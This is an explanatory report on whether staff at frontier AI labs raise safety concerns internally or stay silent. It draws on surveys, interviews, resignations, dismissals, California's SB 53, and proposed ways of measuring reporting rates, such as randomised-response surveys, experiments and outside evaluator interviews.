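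The cases show that a company can ban retaliation in writing and still face disputes over dismissals. OpenAI's policy has prohibited retaliation since 2024, and the company revised it in January 2026, the same month it dismissed Beiermeister and nine months before it dismissed the three researchers. The ban has not settled those disputes because they depend on why the company dismissed the employees, and the published rules are not evidence of that. A court could examine the company's motive if a dismissed employee sued, and California's SB 53 makes such a case easier to win for the employees it covers.

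## What do AI staff say about raising concerns or staying silent?

AI staff who say they have stayed silent mostly cite fear for their careers, and some doubt that speaking up would help. Nobody knows how common this is at frontier labs, because no published survey has asked a representative sample of their staff about reporting. In autumn 2026 many lab employees spoke up about the pace of AI development, but the visible routes were chats with colleagues, appeals to executives and public statements rather than formal reporting channels.

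### Surveys of AI researchers

The surveys with the best samples ask AI researchers what worries them, but not whether they have told anyone. AI Impacts, a research group, received 1,489 responses in December 2024, from about a tenth of the people it contacted. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the median respondent put the chance of AI causing human extinction or severe, permanent damage to humanity at 10%. A University College London team surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, and Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that their answers suggest they are not concerned about that threat.

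Both surveys give reason not to assume that the alarmed employees who talk to journalists are typical of their profession. But the surveys cover AI researchers in general, so frontier lab staff are probably a small minority of the respondents. Frontier lab staff may worry more than other researchers because they work with more powerful models.

### Interviews with lab insiders

By the summer of 2025, AIWI had interviewed current and former staff at several frontier labs, though not systematically. One said they knew little about their company's whistleblowing procedures and felt uncomfortable asking. Another expected that using the official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal.

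Whistleblowing policies are least able to prevent subtle punishment. An employee can point to a dismissal, but would struggle to prove that a manager gave them a dull project or became colder towards them because they reported a concern. Employees who expect subtle punishment would probably expect it to look like the honest performance management that OpenAI's policy exempts.

People who agree to talk to a whistleblowing charity are probably more worried, or more disappointed, than their colleagues. Even so, AIWI got the impression that the system at one or more of the companies was reasonable. The interviews also predate Anthropic's published policy, OpenAI's revised one and SB 53, so more staff may now know the procedures.

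Gladstone AI, a company that wrote a report on AI risks for the US State Department, heard another reason for silence in its interviews. It spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic (Perrigo, 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*). According to Gladstone's chief executive, many of those who shared concerns thought they would lose their influence over later decisions if they blew the whistle publicly.

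Protection from retaliation can't remove that worry. A company could keep a whistleblower on full pay but stop inviting them to meetings about launch decisions. Because the worry is about going public, it could make people more willing to raise concerns internally. Gladstone's account is second-hand and doesn't show how many of the 200 worked at labs, but the motive is easy to believe because many safety researchers join labs to influence them.

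Some staff may stay silent for reasons that have little to do with fear. Jasmine Sun has held long off-the-record interviews with frontier lab researchers. In a summary of a podcast conversation about them, Qureshi writes that the researchers acknowledge the risks and keep building anyway. People who have accepted a risk may see no reason to report it, even if it would frighten an outsider.

### The AIWI and Coventry University survey

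AIWI has since developed an anonymous survey with Coventry University, the most direct attempt so far to ask lab staff themselves. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and has a five-minute core and an optional ten-minute extension. The questions cover which concerns people could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how concerns are evaluated and which channels exist for disclosure.

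Since the survey is anonymous, AIWI can't simply ask for a staff card. It describes four ways of checking that respondents work where they say they do:

- It recruits through particular routes, which give it a first idea of who is answering.
- It looks for odd patterns in how people move through the survey.
- It asks about trivial details that only an insider would know.
- It removes sets of answers that contradict each other.

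These checks should catch pranksters, but a former employee or a contractor could pass them. They also seem to conflict with AIWI's promise of privacy, because AIWI tells respondents that it collects no metadata but lists metadata on survey completion among the things it monitors. It may mean only timings and clicks, but a nervous engineer could notice the inconsistency and leave the survey.

All questions are optional, including the one about the respondent's employer, and AIWI says it won't compare or rank companies. That gives people less reason to make their employer look better or worse than it is. It also means the published results are unlikely to show whether staff at one lab find it easier to speak up than staff at another. AIWI has promised a report, but no results appear to be public yet.

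When the results come, the main difficulty in interpreting them will be that staff chose whether to answer. Suppose the six labs had 10,000 eligible staff, and 1,000 of them had a concern they had kept to themselves. If 10% of that group answered the survey but only 1% of everyone else did, AIWI would receive 190 responses, and 53% would come from people who had stayed silent, compared with a true share of 10%. How AIWI recruited people and how many it approached will therefore matter as much as the headline percentages.

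### Engineers who lack the power to act

*AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (University of Manchester, September 2026) reports on in-depth interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research organisations. The engineers could readily name problems such as inaccurate outputs, unfair automated decisions and systems that nobody could explain. Many also described safeguards they wanted to add but couldn't. The university's researchers call this "ethical awareness without ethical agency".

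The engineers blamed deadlines, tick-box compliance and rewards for speed over rigour. Alessia Vlasceanu, who led the study, said they described workplaces where people suffer professionally for raising concerns. The researchers call it "compliance theatre" when companies signal a commitment to ethics without consistently acting on it, which is close to what other scholars call decoupling.

Raising a concern without effect is a different problem from staying silent. An engineer might ask for two more weeks of testing, hear that the date is fixed and go back to work. The engineer has reported the concern, and a better hotline would not have secured the extra time. A survey that only asked whether people had raised their concerns would count this as a success.

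The university's account doesn't include the number of interviewees or identify any employer as a frontier lab. Such interviews are useful for learning how pressure works but are poor evidence of how often it occurs. The team plans a larger survey of engineers.

### The survey in which 82% had kept quiet

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports the most striking figure about silence, but also the one with the weakest support. In a survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing agency, 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting because raising a concern felt professionally risky, and 54% said this had happened more than once. Asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited fear of losing equity.

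It is unclear how many people answered, how the agency found them or where they worked. "AI workers" could mean researchers at OpenAI or people who add chatbots to shopping websites. Without that information, the survey provides almost no evidence about frontier labs.

Even with a perfect sample, the 82% would show how many workers had ever kept quiet about a concern, not what share of concerns go unreported. Someone who spoke up 20 times and kept quiet once would count. The question also covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so it would include someone who doubted a sales figure and said nothing. Suppose each worker had ten concerns and kept quiet about 15% of them, at random. About 80% of workers would have kept quiet at least once and 46% more than once. Those figures are not far from what the agency found, even though workers in this example spoke up 85% of the time.

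The reasons staff give are more believable than the totals because they match other evidence. OpenAI's old exit terms put equity at risk, and much of a lab researcher's pay can be in shares. Fear of blacklisting is also reasonable in a field with only a handful of frontier employers. A whistleblowing policy offers little protection against it, since a lab's promise not to retaliate doesn't oblige its rivals to hire someone.

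### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

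Coxon was fairly junior, but the posts carried weight because senior colleagues agreed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that two current employees backed parts of his account under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that the more senior employees were more concerned.

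Anthropic did not dispute any of this in its public reply. Its spokesperson said the company had always been open about the risks and was building strong safeguards, according to WHDH's *‘Gambling with our lives’*. Hubinger also clarified that Anthropic, in its risk report, considers today's models unlikely to cause such a disaster.

Coxon's resignation doesn't show that Anthropic's reporting channel failed. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors, and that he feared what the pressure to race would lead to, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. By his own account, then, he had nothing to report that Anthropic's published policy covers.

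He objected partly to who gets to decide. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, he called Anthropic's strategy of building dangerous technology first, because others would be less careful, a gamble that people should not settle in a company's internal chat. No internal channel could have satisfied him on that point, however well Anthropic ran it.

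Coxon also gave up his shares by leaving Anthropic after four months, because employees' shares don't start to vest until they have stayed six. He therefore had no financial interest in making Anthropic's technology sound powerful, which counts against the suspicion that the warning was marketing.

### Where concerns went in autumn 2026

Staff concerns had been building since the Hugging Face hack in July. Coxon's posts brought more of them into the open, by several routes.

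| Route | Who heard the concern | Did the company know who was speaking? | Type of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office chats, encrypted chats and private dinners | Colleagues | Possibly, on office systems | None, unless someone present could act |
| Appeals to executives | Executives | Yes | Internal |
| Posts on X and video interviews | Anyone | Yes | External |
| Anonymous talks with reporters | Readers | Usually not | External |

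None of these would appear in a hotline's figures, and telling colleagues would usually not count as reporting at all.

The best account of the private conversations comes from the New York Times, whose reporters spoke to a dozen employees across Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. In *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*, Isaac and Conger also report seeing an Anthropic group chat in which one employee wrote of Coxon's posts, "It's what we've all been saying." According to the version in The Irish Times, six of the dozen said staff were urging top executives to pause development until better safeguards existed. Reporters find sources through their contacts, and contented employees rarely approach newspapers, so the interviews can show that these conversations took place but not how many staff joined in.

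Executives responded quickly. At a staff meeting that week, Altman said OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and on 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. They had many reasons to do so, including the hack and an open letter in July, but staff who had asked for a slowdown could reasonably have felt heard.

That letter is weaker evidence of dissent than its number of signatories suggests. Pacing the Frontier (2026) lists 1,171, and Nolan later put the number above 1,300. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, and didn't complain about their employers. Signing also took little courage, because Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed too, and both companies welcomed the letter (The Business Times, *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*).

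Some staff wanted something more lasting than a letter. Two days after Coxon's posts, the former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers collectively hold companies to their safety commitments. A coalition could protect staff in a way a hotline can't, because an employer finds it harder to single out one person among hundreds. On 2 October, the day after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (International Business Times, 2026) described researchers as wanting a bigger say on safety.

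Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, has filmed 22 interviews with other current and former lab staff and published 12 of them, Smartmania reports. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda, who still works at Google DeepMind, put it at 10% or more and said he would leave if he didn't think his work reduced the danger. His colleague Mary Phuong told viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her.

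Palisade acknowledges that it approached people it already knew, that those with something to say were more likely to accept, and that safety teams are over-represented in its sample. The videos are useful mainly for showing that a few employees feel able to say such things under their own names.

By late November, people were again raising concerns anonymously. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, who said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some feared that executives would put profit first, and employees at several labs thought their leaders had lost touch with how serious the risks were. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic pointed to delays in pretraining a recent model, which allowed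 for more security.

### Distrust of formal channels, or open argument?

Staff may have gone around the formal channels because they distrusted them, or because they could argue openly with their leaders and didn't need them.

The route staff chose is poor evidence that they distrusted formal channels, because most of these concerns were about problems a compliance team can't fix. Such a team can find out who skipped a test, for example, but has no power to slow down the industry. OpenAI's policy also sends disagreements about safety to ordinary discussion first. Even an employee who fully trusted the Integrity Line would probably have taken a worry about the pace of AI to a chief executive or a colleague.

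Anonymity doesn't prove that staff distrust internal channels. The people who spoke to Mills described unreleased models, and a lab could fire them for that however well its hotline worked. The 16 anonymous cases AIWI has published don't resolve this either, because all of them reached the public or regulators.

What insiders told AIWI before any of this happened is better evidence of distrust, though the number of insiders is unknown. Connor Leahy, of the campaign group ControlAI, gave another possible reason for silence, telling the New York Times that lab staff had long kept quiet in public because they feared seeming alarmist. A ban on retaliation doesn't address this fear of what colleagues think, which can fade quickly once respected people voice the same concerns.

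The case for open argument rests on people such as Hubinger and Marks, who criticised their own industry in public while employed at Anthropic. At OpenAI, the vice president Aidan Clark publicly asked whether things were moving too fast, hours before Coxon resigned, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). All three are senior, and their views were close to those of their chief executives. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of things going very badly at 25% (Ghaffary, 2026, *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*). Employees can fairly safely say that AI might kill everyone when their company's leader says something similar.

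Open argument has a worse record when staff object to a particular decision. The two OpenAI employees who e-mailed executives about weak monitoring before the July hack were free to argue but did not persuade them. A channel to the board would have been most useful to the employees at that point.

So open argument explains the debate about pace fairly well, but junior staff and people with narrower objections still need formal channels. Most of the criticism by named staff also came in the weeks before OpenAI's dismissals on 1 October. One of the dismissed researchers says former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns. If that is right, we would expect fewer lab employees to have criticised their companies by name since then, but nobody seems to have counted.

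## Do labs with better written policies get more internal reporting?

Nobody outside the labs can tell whether labs with better written policies get more internal reporting, because no lab, regulator or outside evaluator is known to have published a count of the safety concerns that staff raise. Even if all five large American labs published counts, only a near-perfect match between policy quality and reporting would be convincing. Surveys and experiments with individual employees are more likely to answer the question, though each could also fail.

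### The counts that labs keep

Some of the figures on internal reporting should already exist. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company to documenting every report that it may have broken the policy and to updating its board on these reports each quarter, whether or not investigators substantiate them. If a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, Anthropic will tell the board promptly but only "may" tell the public. The other big labs should have records too, because SB 53 requires quarterly updates to directors.

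Labs do publish other counts. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, the company sent 126,597 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material, in the first half of 2026. Anthropic sent 15,079. Labs could easily add a count of internal safety concerns, but if a lab announced only two reports in a quarter, colleagues might guess who had made them.

Outsiders have rarely asked labs how many internal reports they receive. The Future of Life Institute asked the labs 16 questions in late 2025, on topics such as deadlines and prohibited forms of retaliation, but none about the number of reports. Members of Congress came closer after three security incidents at Anthropic, when they asked whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of the risk. A follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office listed this among the questions that Anthropic had not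 fully answered.

### Why the labs' counts would not match

OpenAI's policy covers workplace conduct, business practices and the safety of its technology, while Anthropic's published reporting policy covers only breaches of its safety framework. If staff at each lab made 12 reports about breaches of their lab's safety framework and 60 about other matters, the total would be 72 under OpenAI's policy and 12 under Anthropic's, even though staff had spoken up equally often.

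Counting only safety concerns wouldn't solve this, because the total also depends on which channels are counted. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page lists three channels for staff: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for breaches of the framework. The forum could collect hundreds of posts in a year while the anonymous channel received two reports.

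The labs also differ in who works there. Google's code of conduct applies across the company, so a company-wide total would include many people who don't work on frontier models. A lab that employs many safety testers should receive more concerns per employee than one that doesn't, whatever its policy, because finding problems is the testers' job. Press attention probably matters too, since managers who expect news coverage of a dispute may log concerns that managers elsewhere would settle informally.

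OpenAI published its policy after the scandal over its exit agreements, so the number of internal reports there would be hard to interpret. The number might be low because the scandal frightened staff before the policy existed, or high because staff had more to complain about.

Since January 2026, SB 53 has also made the labs more alike by requiring large developers to run an anonymous channel. Smaller differences between policies are harder to link to differences in reporting. For example, if the correlation between policy quality and reporting across many companies were 0.4, a law that halved the spread in policy quality would reduce it to about 0.21, even if the same policy improvement still had the same effect on reporting.

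The law also makes a policy's text a worse guide to practice. AIWI found that OpenAI's revised policy doesn't commit to several things that SB 53 requires, including monthly updates to the reporter and quarterly reports to directors. OpenAI has to do them anyway for the employees the law covers, so another lab that wrote them into its policy would get a higher score without necessarily treating its covered employees any differently than OpenAI does.

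### What a ranking of five labs can show

If OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI published comparable reporting rates, a researcher could rank them by the quality of their written policies and by reporting rate, and see how closely the rankings agreed.

Five labs can be ranked in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. If policies had nothing to do with reporting, each order would be equally likely, so the two rankings would match perfectly by chance 1 time in 120. Four more orders differ from a perfect match only by a swap of two neighbouring labs, such as the second and third.

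| Swaps needed to reach a perfect match | Rankings at that distance | Chance of a match at least this good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 in 120 (0.8%) |
| 1 | 4 | 5 in 120 (4.2%) |
| 2 | 9 | 14 in 120 (11.7%) |
| 3 | 15 | 29 in 120 (24.2%) |

Researchers conventionally want the probability of getting a result by chance to be below 5%. The reporting ranking can differ from the policy ranking by one swap and still meet this threshold, but only if the researcher predicted beforehand that better policies go with more reporting. A researcher equally ready to announce the opposite would have to double the probability from about 4.2% to 8.3%. Trying several measures of reporting also makes a chance match more likely. With three unrelated measures, the probability that at least one comes within a swap of the policy ranking is about 12%.

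The policy ranking isn't stable enough for this test. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) ranked OpenAI first of the five labs and Google last. Four months later Google was first, and by summer 2026 Anthropic was. The last two rankings are two swaps apart, so reporting rates that matched one perfectly would be inconclusive when tested against the other.

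Some of the instability comes from changes in the companies' own answers. In July 2025, xAI told the Future of Life Institute that its policy covered credible safety concerns that might not involve a broken rule, did not provide for anonymous reporting, and required management's approval before an investigation. In November it gave the opposite answer on all three points. xAI may have rewritten its policy in those four months, or a different person may have filled in the form. Outsiders can't check because the policy is private.

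The top three labs' scores were also within 0.3 points of each other in summer 2026, too close to rank. If we treat them as tied, the policy scores predict only that Meta will come fourth for reporting and xAI fifth. That would happen by luck 1 time in 20, so even a perfect match would be borderline significant. Meta wasn't far behind the top three either. If we treat all four as tied, the scores predict only that xAI will come last, which has a 1 in 5 chance of happening by luck.

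Using the scores instead of the ranks would not help much. With five labs, a correlation has to be about 0.88 or higher to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Barnett and Cochran's correlation between the number of reporting channels and disclosures was 0.16, and a study would need about 300 companies to have an 80% chance of detecting one that small. Even if policies worked as well at AI labs as they seem to elsewhere, a comparison of five labs would probably miss the effect, so finding no correlation wouldn't show that policies don't work.

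### Published reporting rates

Regular published figures, which AIWI has asked for, would still be useful because outsiders could follow each lab over time, but only if every lab used the same definitions.

Each lab would have to separate safety concerns from other complaints, say which channels it counted, and give the number of staff who could have used them. It would also need a staff survey to turn the count into a reporting rate.

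Report counts would probably be small. A lab that averaged ten formal safety reports a year would receive between 4 and 17 in nearly all years through chance alone, so a rise from 8 to 14 after a new policy would be weak evidence that the policy had an effect. Labs could also choose what to show. Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that under voluntary self-policing a company "shares only what it wants and hides the rest". Koch runs AIWI and has an interest in the argument, but it seems right here. The labs with the most flattering figures would presumably publish first, and a lab could improve its figures by relabelling routine comments as reports.

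### A repeated survey that hides individual answers

A survey can reach people who noticed a problem and told nobody, but lab staff may not believe it is anonymous. One solution is randomised response, a method that makes each answer uninformative by itself.

Each employee tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, they answer "yes" whatever the truth is. If it lands tails, they answer honestly whether, in the past year, they noticed a safety problem and didn't tell anyone who could act on it. A leaked "yes" wouldn't prove that the employee had kept quiet about a problem, because the coin could have landed heads.

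The researcher can still estimate the overall share. About half of the employees will say "yes" because of the coin. If 60% say "yes" in total, the other 10 points come from the half who answered honestly, so about 20% of staff kept quiet. A second question with another coin toss could estimate the share who noticed a problem. If that were 50%, then 30 out of every 50 employees who noticed a problem would have reported it, a reporting rate of 60%.

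This privacy requires a larger sample, because half of the answers are random. In this example, the coin method would need six times as many respondents as a direct survey to be equally precise. Suppose 20% of staff had kept quiet at one lab and 30% at another. A direct survey would need about 290 people at each lab to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the coin method would need nearly 1,500. Some labs may not have that many staff willing to answer, so the method makes more sense for a single large lab, or for all the labs combined, than for comparing one lab with another.

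Repeating the survey every year would also fill the gap Bjørkelo and Bye found, because it would measure what staff know and believe before they report or stay silent.

The survey could fail if frightened people refuse to answer, or if cautious people say "no" even when the coin tells them to say "yes", which would make silence look rarer than it is. The company might also object. Transformer reports that AIWI received the cease-and-desist letter after asking one company's employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels. A survey with the lab's cooperation would reach more people, but employees might trust it less. AIWI's survey with Coventry University won't show whether labs with better policies get more internal reporting, because AIWI has promised not to compare companies.

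### Experiments with invented cases

An experiment can separate the effect of a policy's text from the effects of everything else about a company by randomly assigning which policy each participant reads. Participants might all read a scenario in which a model is due out in ten days and they believe its tests missed an obvious way to misuse it. Half would then read a policy that sets a deadline for answering safety concerns and lets staff appeal to the board, and the other half would read one that only prohibits retaliation.

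The researcher would separately vary how leaders had treated a colleague who escalated a similar concern last year. Some participants would learn that leaders had publicly thanked the colleague, and others that the company had dismissed the colleague, officially for mishandling confidential information. All participants would then rate from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to escalate their own concern. Wainberg and Perreault's experiment with auditing students varied only the promises, so it couldn't show whether leaders' conduct matters more than the wording.

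If the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, about 500 participants would be enough to detect a 0.3-point effect of either the policy's text or the leaders' conduct. Testing whether a good policy helps only when leaders have behaved well would take about 2,000, because that means comparing two differences, each based on half of the participants. Recruiting 2,000 frontier lab employees would be hard, so most participants would probably be engineers elsewhere, who may have less money at stake and more employers to choose from.

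The experiment would be a poor guide to how many staff would report, because people overestimate their own courage, as the students in Amsterdam did. It could still be a fair guide to whether a better policy or a colleague's dismissal affects reporting more. It would probably understate the effect of the dismissal, since fear seemed to matter more for real decisions than for hypothetical ones in Oelrich's survey. If the dismissal still had the larger effect, that result would therefore be fairly convincing, and more so than a result favoring the policy.

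Even a clear result would show only that a policy can influence people who have just read it, and most employees will have read theirs once, if at all.

### Before and after a dismissal or a new policy

A researcher could instead compare reporting at one lab before and after something changed there, so that lasting differences between labs, such as their size, don't affect the comparison. Two obvious events to study are OpenAI's revision of its reporting policy on 12 January 2026 and its dismissal of three safety researchers on 1 October 2026.

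Trends at the other labs would suggest how reporting at OpenAI might have changed without the dismissals. Suppose OpenAI's staff raised 20 safety concerns a month before the dismissals and 15 afterwards, while the monthly total at the other labs rose from 40 to 48. If concerns at OpenAI would also have risen by 20%, we should have expected 24 a month. The dismissals would then seem to have reduced reporting by nine concerns a month, rather than the five given by a simple before-and-after comparison.

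That calculation assumes that nothing else affected OpenAI differently from its rivals, which is unlikely for autumn 2026. The Hugging Face hack in July was OpenAI's own incident, and Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. The dismissals could also have frightened staff at rival labs into reporting fewer concerns, in which case the comparison would understate the harm. The January date has a different problem. OpenAI revised its policy less than two weeks after SB 53 took effect, so nobody could separate the policy's effect from the law's.

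Losing outspoken people reduces reporting even if their colleagues become no more cautious. If the three researchers had raised 12 of the 100 concerns that OpenAI's staff raised in a year, their departure alone would cut the total to 88. Ghaffary reported in September that several safety staff had resigned from major labs in recent months, so the other labs would have the same problem. A study can avoid this by following the same individuals and excluding those who left.

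The study would also need data from before the event. Researchers can't go back and survey staff in September 2026, and what happened after the dismissals may influence how staff remember how freely they spoke before. The labs' quarterly records are the best surviving evidence for that period, but they cover formal reports and would miss most of what staff said in meetings and chats.

### Confidential interviews by outside evaluators

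Outside evaluators with access to staff could ask them directly what they had noticed and whom they had told. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, proposed that outsiders regularly check whether labs follow their own frameworks. The simplest version would rely on documents such as public statements and organisation charts. A more ambitious one would add staff interviews every 12 months and publish the overall result. Homewood and colleagues note, citing earlier research on audits, that employees may tell a reviewer about problems they kept from senior management.

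Anthropic has committed to commissioning an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed the main procedures in its safety framework. The reviewer could check a sample of reports to see whether Anthropic documented each one, investigated it and told the board. But the review covers procedure rather than outcomes, so the reviewer doesn't have to look for concerns that staff never reported.

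METR's employee-like access at Anthropic is better suited to that question. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's prior approval, though Anthropic can ask it to remove some information, including legally privileged material. That exception could matter a lot here because company lawyers often run internal investigations and may claim the files are privileged. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR can still say publicly what kind of information it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified.

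To estimate a reporting rate, an evaluator would have to choose interviewees at random rather than wait for volunteers. Even then, the sample would be small. If METR interviewed 40 people and ten had noticed a safety problem, six of whom had reported it, the reporting rate would be 60%, plus or minus about 30 percentage points. If none of the 40 described retaliation, as many as 7% of all staff could still have experienced it. METR could learn much more from the interviews about why the other four people who noticed a problem didn't report it.

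Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that staff may censor themselves even with an outsider. Some of the security measures the paper suggests could make this worse. A company that tracks which files reviewers open and appoints someone to coordinate the visit may also learn whom the reviewers met. OpenAI's control over whom Apollo's evaluators can speak with, and its October dismissals, could make its staff less frank than Anthropic's. Interviews could then make it look as if OpenAI's staff have fewer concerns to report.
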